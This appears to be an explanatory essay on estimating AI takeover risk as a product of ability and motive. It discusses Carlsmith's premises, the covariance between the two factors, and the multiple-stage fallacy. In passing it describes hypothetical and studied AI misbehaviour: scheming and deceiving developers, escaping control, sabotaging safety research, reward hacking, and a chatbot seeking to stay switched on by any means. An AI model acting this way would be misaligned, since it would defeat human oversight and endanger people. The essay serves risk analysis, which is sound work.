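# Background beliefs that drive estimates of both AI takeover ability and AI takeover motive

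## Estimating takeover risk from ability and motive

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the world and humans lose the power to decide their own future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, covers such events under the heading "loss of control", in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think it could end in human extinction. Others expect that AI systems will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Based on evidence published before December 2025, the report concluded that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities but fell short of what loss of control would require.

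No AI takeover has happened, so its probability has to be estimated from components rather than past frequency. A natural first step is to consider ability and motive separately. Takeover ability is the capacity of an AI system, or a group of AI systems, to overpower humanity if it tried. Takeover motive means goals that would lead an AI system to try to take power from humans if it saw a good enough chance. A rough estimate of takeover risk is the probability that some system will have the ability, multiplied by the probability that a system with the ability will also have the motive.

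### Why takeover needs both

A future AI system could have takeover ability but no takeover motive. For example, it might run a country's power grid, its banks' security and most of its military drones far better than any human team could, and be able to lock its operators out immediately. It would still have no motive to do so if locking them out would not advance any of its goals and its training had left it with a strong aversion to deceiving people.

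An AI can have a motive for takeover without the ability to carry it out. For example, training might leave a mediocre chatbot with the goal of staying switched on by any means, including pushing every human aside. This chatbot can write a polite email and a short program, but it can't get past the password on the server it runs on. When it tries, an engineer notices the failed logins and deletes it.

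The *International AI Safety Report* adds a further condition to capability and harmful propensity: people must deploy the system where it has, or can gain, the access to do harm. That access is simplest to count as part of ability, since even a highly intelligent system could not take over without it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom says a system has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages would let it achieve complete world domination. *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, extends the idea to groups of AI systems. Several systems might be able to take over only by coordinating. Or many systems might each seize some power without any contact, close enough together in time that humans can't recover. In all these cases, whether the systems have the advantage depends on what would happen if they tried, not on whether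 they will try.

The usual reason to expect AI systems to attempt a takeover is instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so systems with very different goals would all have a reason to seek it. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent won't necessarily pursue power just because it would be useful. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because Thorstad also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Agents have several goals at once and won't always sacrifice the rest to one of them. Even an agent that does pursue some power may not want enough to disempower humanity. The objection shows that we can't infer takeover motives from the usefulness of power alone, so motive needs its own estimate,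 but it doesn't show that such motives will be rare.

### Credences, possible worlds and cruxes

The terms "credence" and "possible world" make such estimates easier to discuss. A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. For example, a family plans to take the ferry to an island on Saturday and have lunch at the beach café, and one of them has a 30% credence that there will be a storm. Each complete way that Saturday might turn out is a possible world. In one, there is a storm, the ferry stays in port and the café never opens. In another, the sun shines, the ferry sails and the café has run out of fish. A 30% credence in a storm means that the person assigns a total probability of 30% to the worlds with a storm.

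A crux is a belief that, if changed, would change one's estimate of something else. A shared crux would change one's estimates of both takeover ability and takeover motive. In the same way, a belief about whether there will be a storm can affect two estimates at once. Someone who hears a gale warning will think a ferry is less likely to sail and a café is less likely to open, although the café has no influence on the ferry.

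### Carlsmith's six premises

The standard decomposition of takeover risk comes from Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems with three properties:

- Advanced capability: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
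- Agentic planning: it makes and carries out plans, in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world.
- Strategic awareness: those models are good enough to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over humans.

Carlsmith calls these APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. AlphaGo plans its moves in the board game Go, but it models only the board, so it has no strategic awareness. Carlsmith deliberately sets a low bar for advanced capability. An APS system doesn't have to be a superintelligence that beats humans at everything, and some APS systems would pose little threat even in combination. A system counts as an agentic planner if we can predict what it does by treating it as a planner with objectives, even if it has no feelings or inner life.

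The argument has six premises about the years up to 2070. Carlsmith gave each one a credence assuming all the earlier ones are true. The table uses Thorstad's short labels for the premises, and the running product at each premise is the probability that that premise and all earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Claim | Credence | Running product | Mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% | Ability |
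| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them. | 80% | 52% | Both |
| Alignment Difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% | Motive |
| Power-Seeking | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% | Both |
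| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | 5.4% | Ability |
| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. | 95% | 5.1% | Neither |

The original estimate was about 5%, and Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit the premises exactly. Carlsmith never meant readers to rely heavily on this number. Low-end and high-end guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and which considerations were salient. In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note raising the overall estimate to more than 10%, but did not change the figures for the individual premises.

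In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), Carlsmith gives a "double-digit" probability that the technology AI companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species. This figure has no 2070 deadline and isn't derived from the six premises, so it isn't directly comparable to the earlier estimates.

AI progress since 2021 bears most directly on the possibility premise. Someone who now treats that premise as certain and keeps Carlsmith's other five credences gets an overall estimate of about 8% instead of 5%.

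### Which premises measure what

Possibility belongs under ability, though it also bears on motive, because planning and strategic awareness are part of what makes something an APS system, and a system without them could hardly have a takeover motive. Incentives belongs under both for the same reason. Carlsmith puts 20% on Incentives being false, mostly because collections of narrow, specialised systems might do the valuable work without together forming a strategic planner. There would then be plenty of powerful AI, but nothing with both the reach and the goals that the argument needs.

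Alignment Difficulty is the premise closest to pure motive, because it concerns whether developers can build capable systems whose objectives don't lead them to seek power. But it also depends partly on ability. Carlsmith requires only that a system not seek power in the situations it will actually encounter, and a system with limited capabilities under good monitoring will encounter fewer situations in which a power grab looks worthwhile.

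Power-Seeking mixes the two thoroughly. A trillion dollars of damage takes considerable ability as well as bad goals, and ability also affects whether a system makes the attempt. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Carlsmith treats the decision as a comparison between the system's favourite takeover plan and its best alternative. The comparison depends on several things:

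- how much the system values the world it would get by taking over;
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way;
- how satisfied it would be with the alternative;
- how likely it thinks the plan is to succeed;
- how bad a failed attempt would be by its own standards.

The likelihood of success depends largely on ability, so a system with thoroughly power-hungry goals might behave well for years because it expects a takeover attempt to fail. The definition of takeover motive includes the words "if it saw a good enough chance" so that it covers systems that hold back only for this reason.

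Disempowerment also depends mostly on ability. The damage in Power-Seeking is about equal to that of six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far less than the permanent defeat of nearly everyone. Whether AI systems could go on to cause that defeat depends on how strong they are relative to people who would already have been warned by the earlier damage. Catastrophe is a judgement about how bad the outcome would be, and matters little for the relation between ability and motive.

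Other versions of the argument separate motive from ability more cleanly. *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, claims that AI systems with long-term goals may be inclined to seek power, and separately that they could succeed. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) likewise separates power-seeking from disempowerment in restating Carlsmith's premises. But critics and forecasters have examined Carlsmith's version most. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, objects that it multiplies the probabilities of premises that may share a cause, while reviewers and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) have assigned very different probabilities to the same premises.

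### How developers train AI systems

Knowing roughly where an AI system's skills and goals come from helps explain what might change both estimates at once. Today's leading systems are built with deep learning. Developers run huge numbers of examples through a neural network, a web of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units to reduce the network's errors. Developers don't write the resulting skills by hand, nor whatever goals the network ends up with. Carlsmith describes developers as selecting for systems that score well on some measure of behaviour, without directly controlling or understanding the systems' objectives.

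Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model receives a passage of mostly human-written text and predicts what comes next. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's connections to make the actual continuation more probable. Repeating this over an enormous amount of text teaches the model grammar, facts, and a good deal about how people reason and argue, because all of these help with prediction.

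In reinforcement learning, which for language models usually comes after pretraining, the model produces an answer or a series of actions and receives a score, called a reward. The algorithm then makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from a human rater or from an automatic check, such as whether a computer program passes its tests. Either way, it is a proxy for what the developers want, and behaviour can score well without being what they want. Thorstad retells the case of a simple artificial agent that was rewarded for having few visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering.

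Generalization is how a trained model behaves on inputs and in situations unlike those it was trained on. Another of Thorstad's examples is an agent trained in a game to open chests with keys. It learned the goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests, and when researchers put it in places with plenty of keys, it gathered keys and ignored the chests. Its goal generalized badly, even though it was still good at finding keys.

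### Three candidate shared cruxes

Three beliefs about deep learning may drive estimates of both takeover ability and takeover motive. The first is about whether the skills and goals a model shows in training generalize to situations it has never met. The second is about whether capability arrives in sharp jumps, rising far above the earlier trend over a short time or after a small change in inputs. The third is about whether pretraining gives models human-like values, so that a model that learns to predict human writing also comes to care about some of the things people care about.

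## Dependence inside one system and correlation across possible worlds

Someone unsure about one of these beliefs may have reason to expect takeover ability and takeover motive to go together. But they can go together in several ways, and evidence of one is easy to mistake for evidence of another.

- Within-system dependence is a causal link between ability and motive inside one AI system. For example, becoming more capable might make a system more likely to form hostile goals.
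- Correlation across possible worlds belongs to one person's credences. A person has it if they think motive is more (or less) common in the worlds where AI systems could take over than in the worlds where they couldn't.
- Correlation across people belongs to a population. It exists if people who give high answers on ability tend to give high (or low) answers on motive.

When someone combines their own estimates of AI takeover ability and motive, the result depends on how the two correlate across possible worlds. A causal link inside AI systems, or a pattern of agreement among experts, matters only if it gives that person a reason to think ability and motive tend to occur together.

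### How ability could change motive

*Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains an argument for dependence within one system. Redwood calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives its developers and works against them, which is close to, but not quite the same as, having a takeover motive.

Redwood expects more capable AIs to do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read. An AI that can work through a long plan without writing any of it down could come to work against its developers without their noticing or training it out. Here ability contributes to motive. Redwood also expects developers to get more of their systems' ability from methods such as reinforcement learning on long tasks, which it thinks make misalignment more likely. In that case the training is a common cause of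 ability and motive, since it makes the system more capable and also distorts its goals.

Redwood's other reasons for thinking that risk rises with capability concern AIs' ability to take over, rather than their motive. Companies will run very capable AIs on a massive scale, with more access and less checking, because doing so is productive. Such AIs will also be better at sabotaging safety research, escaping their developers' control and then defeating humans in a contest for power.

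Redwood's guesses about the total risk rise steeply with AI capability. For AIs that make AI research three times as fast, the risk is about as bad as a 0.25% chance of AI takeover. The equivalent chance is about 5% for AIs that make the research ten times as fast, and 25% for AIs just capable enough to automate it fully. Redwood calls these guesses very uncertain, and they assume that the AI company makes no special effort to address non-obvious misalignment.

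We can't infer from this hundredfold rise how much more likely the motive becomes. If the chance of motive stayed at 50% while the chance that an AI with the motive would succeed rose from 0.5% to 50%, the total risk would still rise from 0.25% to 25%. *How will we update about scheming?* (Greenblatt, 2025) is a better source for motive alone. It gives a probability of about 25% that the first AIs that can make top human experts obsolete will be schemers, meaning misaligned, power-seeking AIs that plot against their creators. This estimate and Redwood's 25% don't together imply that schemers always win, because the two figures concern different levels of capability and Redwood's measures how bad the risk is overall.

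Redwood's best guess is that AIs will have a motive for takeover before they have the ability. It expects egregious misalignment to become plausible (more than 5% likely) well before the overall risk passes 3%. It is less confident of this if AIs keep reasoning in text that people can read, since misalignment might then become plausible only at very high capability.

Ability and motive can be dependent within one system without being correlated across possible worlds. Suppose a company finishes training a system and then tests it so thoroughly that an engineer knows exactly what it can do. The engineer also knows that a longer training run would have produced a stronger system with a greater chance of hostile goals, so ability and motive are causally linked. But the system has the same ability in every world that the engineer still considers possible, so its ability can't correlate with its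 goals across those worlds, even if the engineer is very unsure about the goals.

### Correlation without a causal link

Two things can also be correlated across possible worlds when neither affects the other. Suppose a couple buys a new house without knowing whether the builder was careful or careless. In the first storm, the garage roof leaks. The couple should now worry more about the kitchen wiring, even though no water has reached it. The leak is evidence that the builder was careless, and a careless builder is more likely to have botched the wiring.

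The couple could learn about the wiring from the leak only because they were unsure how carefully the builder worked. Similarly, someone may be unsure about a fact of deep learning that would make AI systems both more powerful and more likely to want power. For that person, news that AI systems are powerful is also evidence that the systems want power, even if ability never affects goals inside any system.

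### Correlation across people

People's answers to two questions can be correlated even if none of them sees a connection between the questions. Joshi, in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, discusses a survey of 406 Americans on nine political claims. People who wanted a higher federal minimum wage also tended to think that the police unfairly target African Americans. The correlation was 0.44, about as strong as the one between height and weight among male college students, even though someone could easily accept either claim and reject the other.

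Mistrust might be enough to produce such patterns. In *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, Weatherall and O'Connor (2020) modeled agents who investigate several questions and share their evidence, but mistrust evidence from anyone whose beliefs differ from their own. The agents form factions, and an agent's belief about one question becomes a good predictor of its beliefs about the others.

The same thing could happen with AI. Ten forecasters might put ability at 0.8 and motive at 0.7, while ten others put them at 0.2 and 0.1. If every forecaster thinks that learning about ability would tell them nothing about motive, they each multiply their two numbers, so the first group gets 0.56 and the second gets 0.02. The estimates of ability and motive are then perfectly correlated across forecasters, even though no forecaster thinks ability and motive are correlated across possible worlds.

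Conversely, if all twenty forecasters had exactly the same credences, their answers wouldn't differ and so couldn't be correlated, but each forecaster might still be sure that ability and motive are correlated. So a correlation between survey answers on ability and motive wouldn't by itself show that anyone should treat the two as correlated in their own credences.

### The covariance formula

The effect of a shared crux on one person's estimate is easy to calculate. Let A be the claim that some future AI system will have takeover ability, and M the claim that the same system will have takeover motive. Let *a* and *m* be the probabilities the person would give to A and M if they knew the answer to the crux. Since they don't know the answer, they don't know which values of *a* and *m* apply.

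Suppose that once we fix the answer to the crux, A and M are independent, so that learning one would tell the person nothing more about the other. Then the probability of both, under that answer, is *a* × *m*. The person's overall probability of both is the average of this product over the possible answers, each weighted by their credence in it:

P(A and M) = average of (*a* × *m*)

The covariance of *a* and *m* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive if high values of *a* tend to come with high values of *m*, and negative if they tend to come with low ones:

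Cov(*a*, *m*) = average of (*a* × *m*) − (average of *a*) × (average of *m*)

The average of *a* is just the person's overall probability of A, and likewise for *m* and M. Substituting these and rearranging gives:

P(A and M) = P(A) × P(M) + Cov(*a*, *m*)

So someone who multiplies their overall estimates of ability and motive gets the wrong answer by exactly the covariance.

### An example with one crux

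Suppose a person gives the crux a credence of 0.5. If it is true, they put the probability of takeover ability at 0.8 and of takeover motive at 0.7. If it is false, they put ability at 0.2 and motive at 0.1.

| | Crux true | Crux false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Motive | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.29 |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The true joint probability is 0.29, which is 45% higher. The difference of 0.09 is the covariance. Almost all of the 0.29 comes from worlds where the crux is true.

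Because of this correlation, learning that the system has takeover ability should also raise the person's estimate of motive. Ability is four times as likely if the crux is true as if it is false, so their credence in the crux rises from 0.5 to 0.8. Their estimate of motive then rises from 0.40 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. If they learned instead that the system lacked the ability, their estimate would fall to 0.22.

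The correct calculation multiplies the 0.5 probability of ability by 0.58, the estimate of motive for systems that have the ability, which gives 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.29. Using 0.40 instead is a mistake because it is an average over all worlds, including the many in which the system is too weak for its goals to matter much.

The effect on motive could also run the other way, with a probability of motive of 0.1 if the crux is true and 0.7 if it is false. This would make sense if whatever made AI systems powerful also made their goals safer. The average probabilities of ability and motive are still 0.5 and 0.4, and their product is still 0.20, but the joint probability is now the average of 0.08 and 0.14, which is 0.11. Learning that the system has takeover ability would now lower the estimate of motive from 0.40 to 0.22. The joint probability is more than twice as high in the first case as in the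 second, although the separate estimates of ability and motive are the same.

For a crux with only two possible answers, there is a shortcut. If *p* is the credence that the crux is true, then:

Cov(*a*, *m*) = *p* × (1 − *p*) × (change in ability) × (change in motive)

Each change is the value if the crux is true minus the value if it is false. In the original example, the covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.09. If the crux didn't affect one of the estimates, it wouldn't be a shared crux, and the covariance would be zero. The covariance is also zero if the person is certain about the crux, because one of the two cases then has probability zero.

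The covariance is largest when *p* is 0.5, but ignoring it can cause a larger proportional error for someone who doubts the crux. If the credence in the crux falls to 0.1 and the other figures stay the same, ability averages 0.26 and motive 0.16, so multiplying them gives about 0.042. The true joint probability is 0.074, nearly 80% higher. With a credence of 0.9, the joint probability is only about 7% higher than the product.

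### The same problem in nuclear safety

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have known about this effect for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls it the state-of-knowledge correlation and explains it with the example of a system that has two valves of the same type and fails only if both fail to open. Analysts don't know exactly how often valves of this type fail, but the rate is the same for both.

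Suppose the valves' shared chance of failure is equally likely to be 1% or 9%. The chance that both fail is then the average of 1% × 1% and 9% × 9%, which is 0.41%. Multiplying the average chance of failure, 5%, by itself gives only 0.25%. The covariance formula explains the gap, with the same unknown number in place of both *a* and *m*. The covariance of a number with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so ignoring the correlation between identical valves can only make a plant look safer than it is. Ability and motive are different quantities, so ignoring a correlation between them could make an estimate too high or too low.

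The NRC also warns analysts not to confuse this effect with common-cause failures, in which a single event such as a flood might disable both valves. That would be a physical link between the valves, comparable to within-system dependence. Accounting for one effect doesn't account for the other, so a model of the plant should include both.

The effect on a whole plant is often small. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) found that the effect raised the estimated frequency of reactor core damage by less than 10% in several sample models. A plant can fail in many ways, and most don't depend on two parts whose failure rates share the same uncertainty. But the effect can be large when a failure does depend on such parts, as when two valves must rupture together, and it grows as the uncertainty widens.

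An estimate of takeover risk is more like the two valves than the whole plant, because it has only a few factors, a shared crux could affect several of them, and people are enormously uncertain about each. Engineers can also reduce the correlation by collecting separate failure records for different kinds of valves, but nobody can collect such records for AI takeover, which has never happened.

### When fixing the crux leaves some dependence

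The formula assumed that A and M are independent once the person knows the answer to the crux. This may be false for two reasons. There may be another shared crux that the person hasn't considered, or ability may affect motive inside each system, as Redwood argues. The formula then needs an extra term:

P(A and M) = P(A) × P(M) + Cov(*a*, *m*) + average remaining covariance

For each answer to the crux, the remaining covariance is the probability of both A and M minus the product of their separate probabilities.

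Suppose that, in the original example, gaining takeover ability also makes a system more likely to want power. If the crux is true, motive still has an overall probability of 0.7, but it is 0.8 for systems with the ability and 0.3 for systems without it. The probability of both is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, instead of 0.56. If the crux is false, motive still has an overall probability of 0.1, but it is 0.3 with the ability and 0.05 without it. The probability of both is then 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, instead of 0.02.

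The overall joint probability is 0.35, the average of 0.64 and 0.06. Of this, 0.20 comes from multiplying the averages, 0.09 from the shared crux and 0.06 from the causal link. However strong the dependence, the joint probability can't exceed the overall probability of motive, which is 0.40.

The remaining covariance could also be negative. For example, developers might take more care over the goals of their most capable systems, which would reduce the joint probability and could cancel some or all of the crux's effect. Finding one convincing shared crux therefore isn't enough to determine the size or even the direction of the overall correlation.

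### Correlation from trusting one thinker

Carlsmith further distinguishes metaphysical from epistemic correlation when replying to Soares in their *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021). Soares had suggested that if the early premises of the takeover argument come true, some underlying force probably makes the later ones more likely too. Carlsmith agreed and looked for that force. The difficulty of aligning AI seemed "pretty uncorrelated, in a metaphysical sense" with how soon advanced AI arrives or how well civilisation responds to it. Carlsmith's best candidate for connecting them was "more epistemically-flavored", namely that "Eliezer is right about stuff", referring to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction.

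Two things are correlated in the metaphysical sense if one affects the other or some third fact affects both. Nothing obvious connects the technical difficulty of alignment with the competence of governments in this way, but the two can still be connected through a person's evidence. Yudkowsky is pessimistic about both, so someone who saw governments respond as badly as he expected might reasonably take his view of alignment more seriously.

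The candidate beliefs about deep learning are closer to the metaphysical kind. If the way neural networks generalize affects both the abilities and the motives of AI systems, then a fact about the networks connects the two. The covariance formula works equally well for either kind, whether the crux is "neural networks generalize well" or "Yudkowsky is a reliable guide to AI".

It's less clear whether trust in a thinker is a good reason to correlate one's estimates. Dellsén argues in *Interthematic Polarization* that it often is. People hold false beliefs because they reasoned badly or had misleading evidence, and both problems tend to carry over to other subjects. Someone whose sources misled them about climate change may well rely on the same sources about vaccines. It's therefore often rational to trust a person less on one subject because they were wrong about another, even if the subjects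 are unrelated.

Dellsén argues that the mistake is still some evidence against the person, although perhaps not much, unless we are certain they were just having a bad day. There are also exceptions, since being bad at very difficult mathematics needn't make someone bad at understanding why people behave as they do.

By similar reasoning, if a forecaster is right about the growth of AI ability, that is some reason to listen to them about motive. How strong a reason this is depends on whether the same knowledge and skill help with both. Predicting that AI systems will soon write excellent software takes a good sense of technological trends, which may be little help in predicting what goals the systems will have.

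Assuming that one side is right about everything is also a mistake. A newcomer might decide that either the gloomy or the cheerful camp among the twenty forecasters must be right, and give each a credence of 0.5. The newcomer would then have exactly the credences in the table, with a joint probability of 0.29, although no forecaster's own credences have any such correlation.

Joshi gives a reason to be suspicious of this. If one political side is right about a long list of unrelated issues, the other side must be wrong about nearly all of them, which is much worse than it would do by guessing. It's hard to think of a realistic way of forming beliefs that would fail so consistently. An engineer with the wrong figure for the moon's gravity would get many calculations about a moon landing wrong, but only because they all depend on that figure.

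If Yudkowsky turns out to be an unreliable guide, we should go back to what we would have thought without his opinion, rather than conclude the opposite of what he believes. This makes a large difference to the correlation. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.2 that Yudkowsky is reliable. If he is, they would put both ability and motive at 0.9. If he isn't, they would put ability at 0.5 and motive at 0.3. Multiplying the average for ability by the average for motive gives about 0.24, but the true joint probability is about 0.28.

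Suppose instead that they took Yudkowsky's claims to be probably false if he is unreliable, and put both ability and motive at 0.1 in that case. Multiplying the averages would give about 0.07, while the joint probability would be 0.17. Accounting for the correlation would more than double the estimate, but only because of an assumption that is probably wrong.

Trust in a thinker can therefore justify some correlation, though probably a modest one, and it risks counting the same evidence twice. Someone who has already adjusted their estimates for Yudkowsky's arguments should adjust them again out of trust in him only if they think he knows something the arguments leave out. If Yudkowsky's views on ability and motive both follow from one belief about how intelligence works, it is better to use that belief as the crux, because researchers can test it directly. Carlsmith similarly recommends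 turning whatever drives a correlation between premises into a premise of its own.

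## Multiplying premises that share a cause

Carlsmith's advice to make the driver of a correlation into a premise was part of his reply to Soares, who had objected to how Carlsmith's estimate multiplies premises. The objection is older than the dispute about AI, and its standard example comes from American politics.

### Nate Silver's six stages

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass, from the early free-for-all to the party convention, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Six 50% chances multiply to about 1.6%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of passing the other two, compared with the 25% implied by Silver's figures.

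Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy: getting too low a probability by splitting a claim into many stages and giving each a moderate probability. He thinks three errors usually contribute to it:

- People give a later stage the probability it seems to have today, when they should imagine that every earlier stage has already gone through and ask how likely it would be then.
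- They treat a stage as necessary when there are ways around it. Trump won so many delegates that there was no convention fight, as Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out, so he never faced Silver's last stage.
- They prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

Yudkowsky's worst example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics would work, meaning that people frozen after death could one day be revived. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were already conditional on the earlier stages going well, and that he'd like to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter thought conditioning properly was harder than this suggests. Kaufman's figures gave only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having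 become a big and successful industry, that would also make most of the later stages more likely to succeed.

Good forecasters often multiply stage probabilities. Another commenter recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, did it all the time.

### Soares's argument

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that someone who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step of an argument a probability near 50%. Multiplying the probabilities of *n* steps then pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the argument is about. Three steps give 12.5% and six give about 1.6%. Carlsmith's estimate of 5% lies between these, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

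Soares then explains why he expects some underlying force to link the premises. The future usually surprises us, so if it passes through the first two stages that somebody named in advance, that person probably had some real insight, and we should be much less uncertain about the remaining stages. The later conditional probabilities should therefore be so extreme that splitting the claim into more steps couldn't lower the total any further.

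Soares's own credences for a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. For the six-premise version they are 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He chose both sets quickly, and he takes the eight-point drop as a sign that even he doesn't fully correct for the fallacy.

### What correct conditional probabilities look like

The probability that several things all happen always equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If these conditional probabilities are right, they already include any correlation between the steps, and a further correction would count it twice. Multiplying is therefore valid as long as people supply the right conditional probabilities.

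Carlsmith suggests that Trump's chances may have depended on whether he was a very effective campaigner. Suppose a forecaster in 2015 had a 20% credence that he was, and gave him a 90% chance of passing each stage if he was and a 40% chance if he wasn't. His chance of passing the first stage was then 50%, as Silver said. But each stage he passed was evidence that he was a very effective campaigner, which made him more likely to pass the next one.

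| Stage | Credence, before the stage, that Trump is an effective campaigner | Chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% |

The chances in the last column multiply to 11%, about seven times the result of using 50% for every stage. This is the same covariance effect as in the valves and the two-factor example, but it grows with each extra stage. Once Trump had passed four stages, the forecaster would give him a 72% chance of passing the last two. The figures are invented, so their closeness to the markets' 74% means little, but they show that a low forecast in August and a high one in March can both be reasonable. Arbital also allows that Silver's low starting figure might not have been a mistake.

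They also show why the fallacy is easy to commit. In August 2015, few people would have been comfortable giving Trump an 87% chance at the convention, even assuming he had won everything before it. Yudkowsky suspects that people update less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

### Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith thinks some claims really are conjunctive, so an argument with many steps isn't always misleading. Suppose someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then, shortly afterward, on next New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. You should estimate the probability of each part more or less separately and multiply them, though if you do win the lottery, you should start to suspect that the person had some way of knowing. The skill in splitting up a claim lies in finding how many separate things it really depends on.

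Carlsmith advises making the shared cause a premise. In the Trump example, we estimate the probability that he is an effective campaigner and multiply it by the probability that he wins if he is one. We then add the probability that he is not an effective campaigner but wins anyway. With the figures above, the first case contributes 10.6 percentage points and the second only 0.3.

For AI takeover, Carlsmith named three candidates for the shared cause:

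- Fast or concentrated takeoff. A fast takeoff is a short passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI, and a concentrated one leaves a single project or system far ahead. Either could leave less time to find bad goals and also make the systems harder to stop.
- General civilisational incompetence. A careless civilisation might deploy systems that it should have known were dangerous, and then also fail to respond to the damage.
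- "Eliezer is right about stuff", the epistemic candidate.

Carlsmith offered these as salient possibilities and didn't estimate how much any of them would change the total. Takeoff is the closest of the three to a belief about deep learning.

Soares had also recommended paying more attention to other routes to catastrophe, since it could happen even if one of the six premises were false. Carlsmith could think of some, such as people deploying a misaligned system by accident, but doubted that they made up more than half of the total risk. Carlsmith also didn't think the argument could be much shorter than three premises: advanced AI has to arrive, alignment has to be a real problem, and people have to fail to solve it. Someone can reasonably be unsure about each for different reasons.

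### How much of the gap is correlation?

Soares argued that few AI systems could do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, because the range of capability between the two is narrow. Carlsmith was sympathetic, and had been thinking about raising the probability of Disempowerment to reflect more correlation between AI doing a trillion dollars of damage and humanity losing power completely.

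We can check how much this would matter by comparing the two sets of credences.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares | Soares's figure divided by Carlsmith's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 85% | 1.31 |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 1.25 |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 90% | 2.25 |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 95% | 1.46 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 2.38 |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 1.05 |
| All six | 5.1% | 69% | 13.4 |

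Disempowerment has the largest ratio, so Soares is right that correlation could matter a lot there. But even if a trillion dollars of damage always led to disempowerment, Carlsmith's total would rise only to about 13%. The next largest ratio is for Alignment Difficulty. Poor conditioning is unlikely to explain that one, because the two premises before it have little bearing on how hard it is to give advanced systems safe goals. Soares also has direct reasons for his 90%. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that one's code will have no bugs, and he points out that natural selection trained humans hard for reproduction and they still invented condoms. He and Carlsmith would therefore still disagree about motive even if both conditioned perfectly.

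Soares himself thought the gap was too large to come from method alone. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%, whereas the 1-in-2ⁿ rule would predict a rise from about 1.6% with six premises to 12.5% with three. This is some evidence that the number of steps didn't determine his answer, but it is fairly weak, because he may have chosen the three credences to agree with the earlier six.

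### Conjunctive arguments for survival

Carlsmith also restated the argument positively, as a case for avoiding catastrophe, and got about 95%. Soares wasn't reassured. In that version, humanity still survives if any one premise fails, so moderate uncertainty about each premise pushes the estimate of survival towards 63 in 64 with six premises, or 7 in 8 with three.

For a fairer comparison, Soares suggested an argument in which survival requires several things to go right. Suppose humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is pretty easy, and researchers take the problem seriously and handle it competently. Someone might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, though these weren't Soares's own estimates. Survival would then be 22.5% likely, so moderate credences would produce a 77.5% chance of doom. Soares wanted people to reconcile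 the conjunctive arguments for catastrophe and for survival instead of choosing one.

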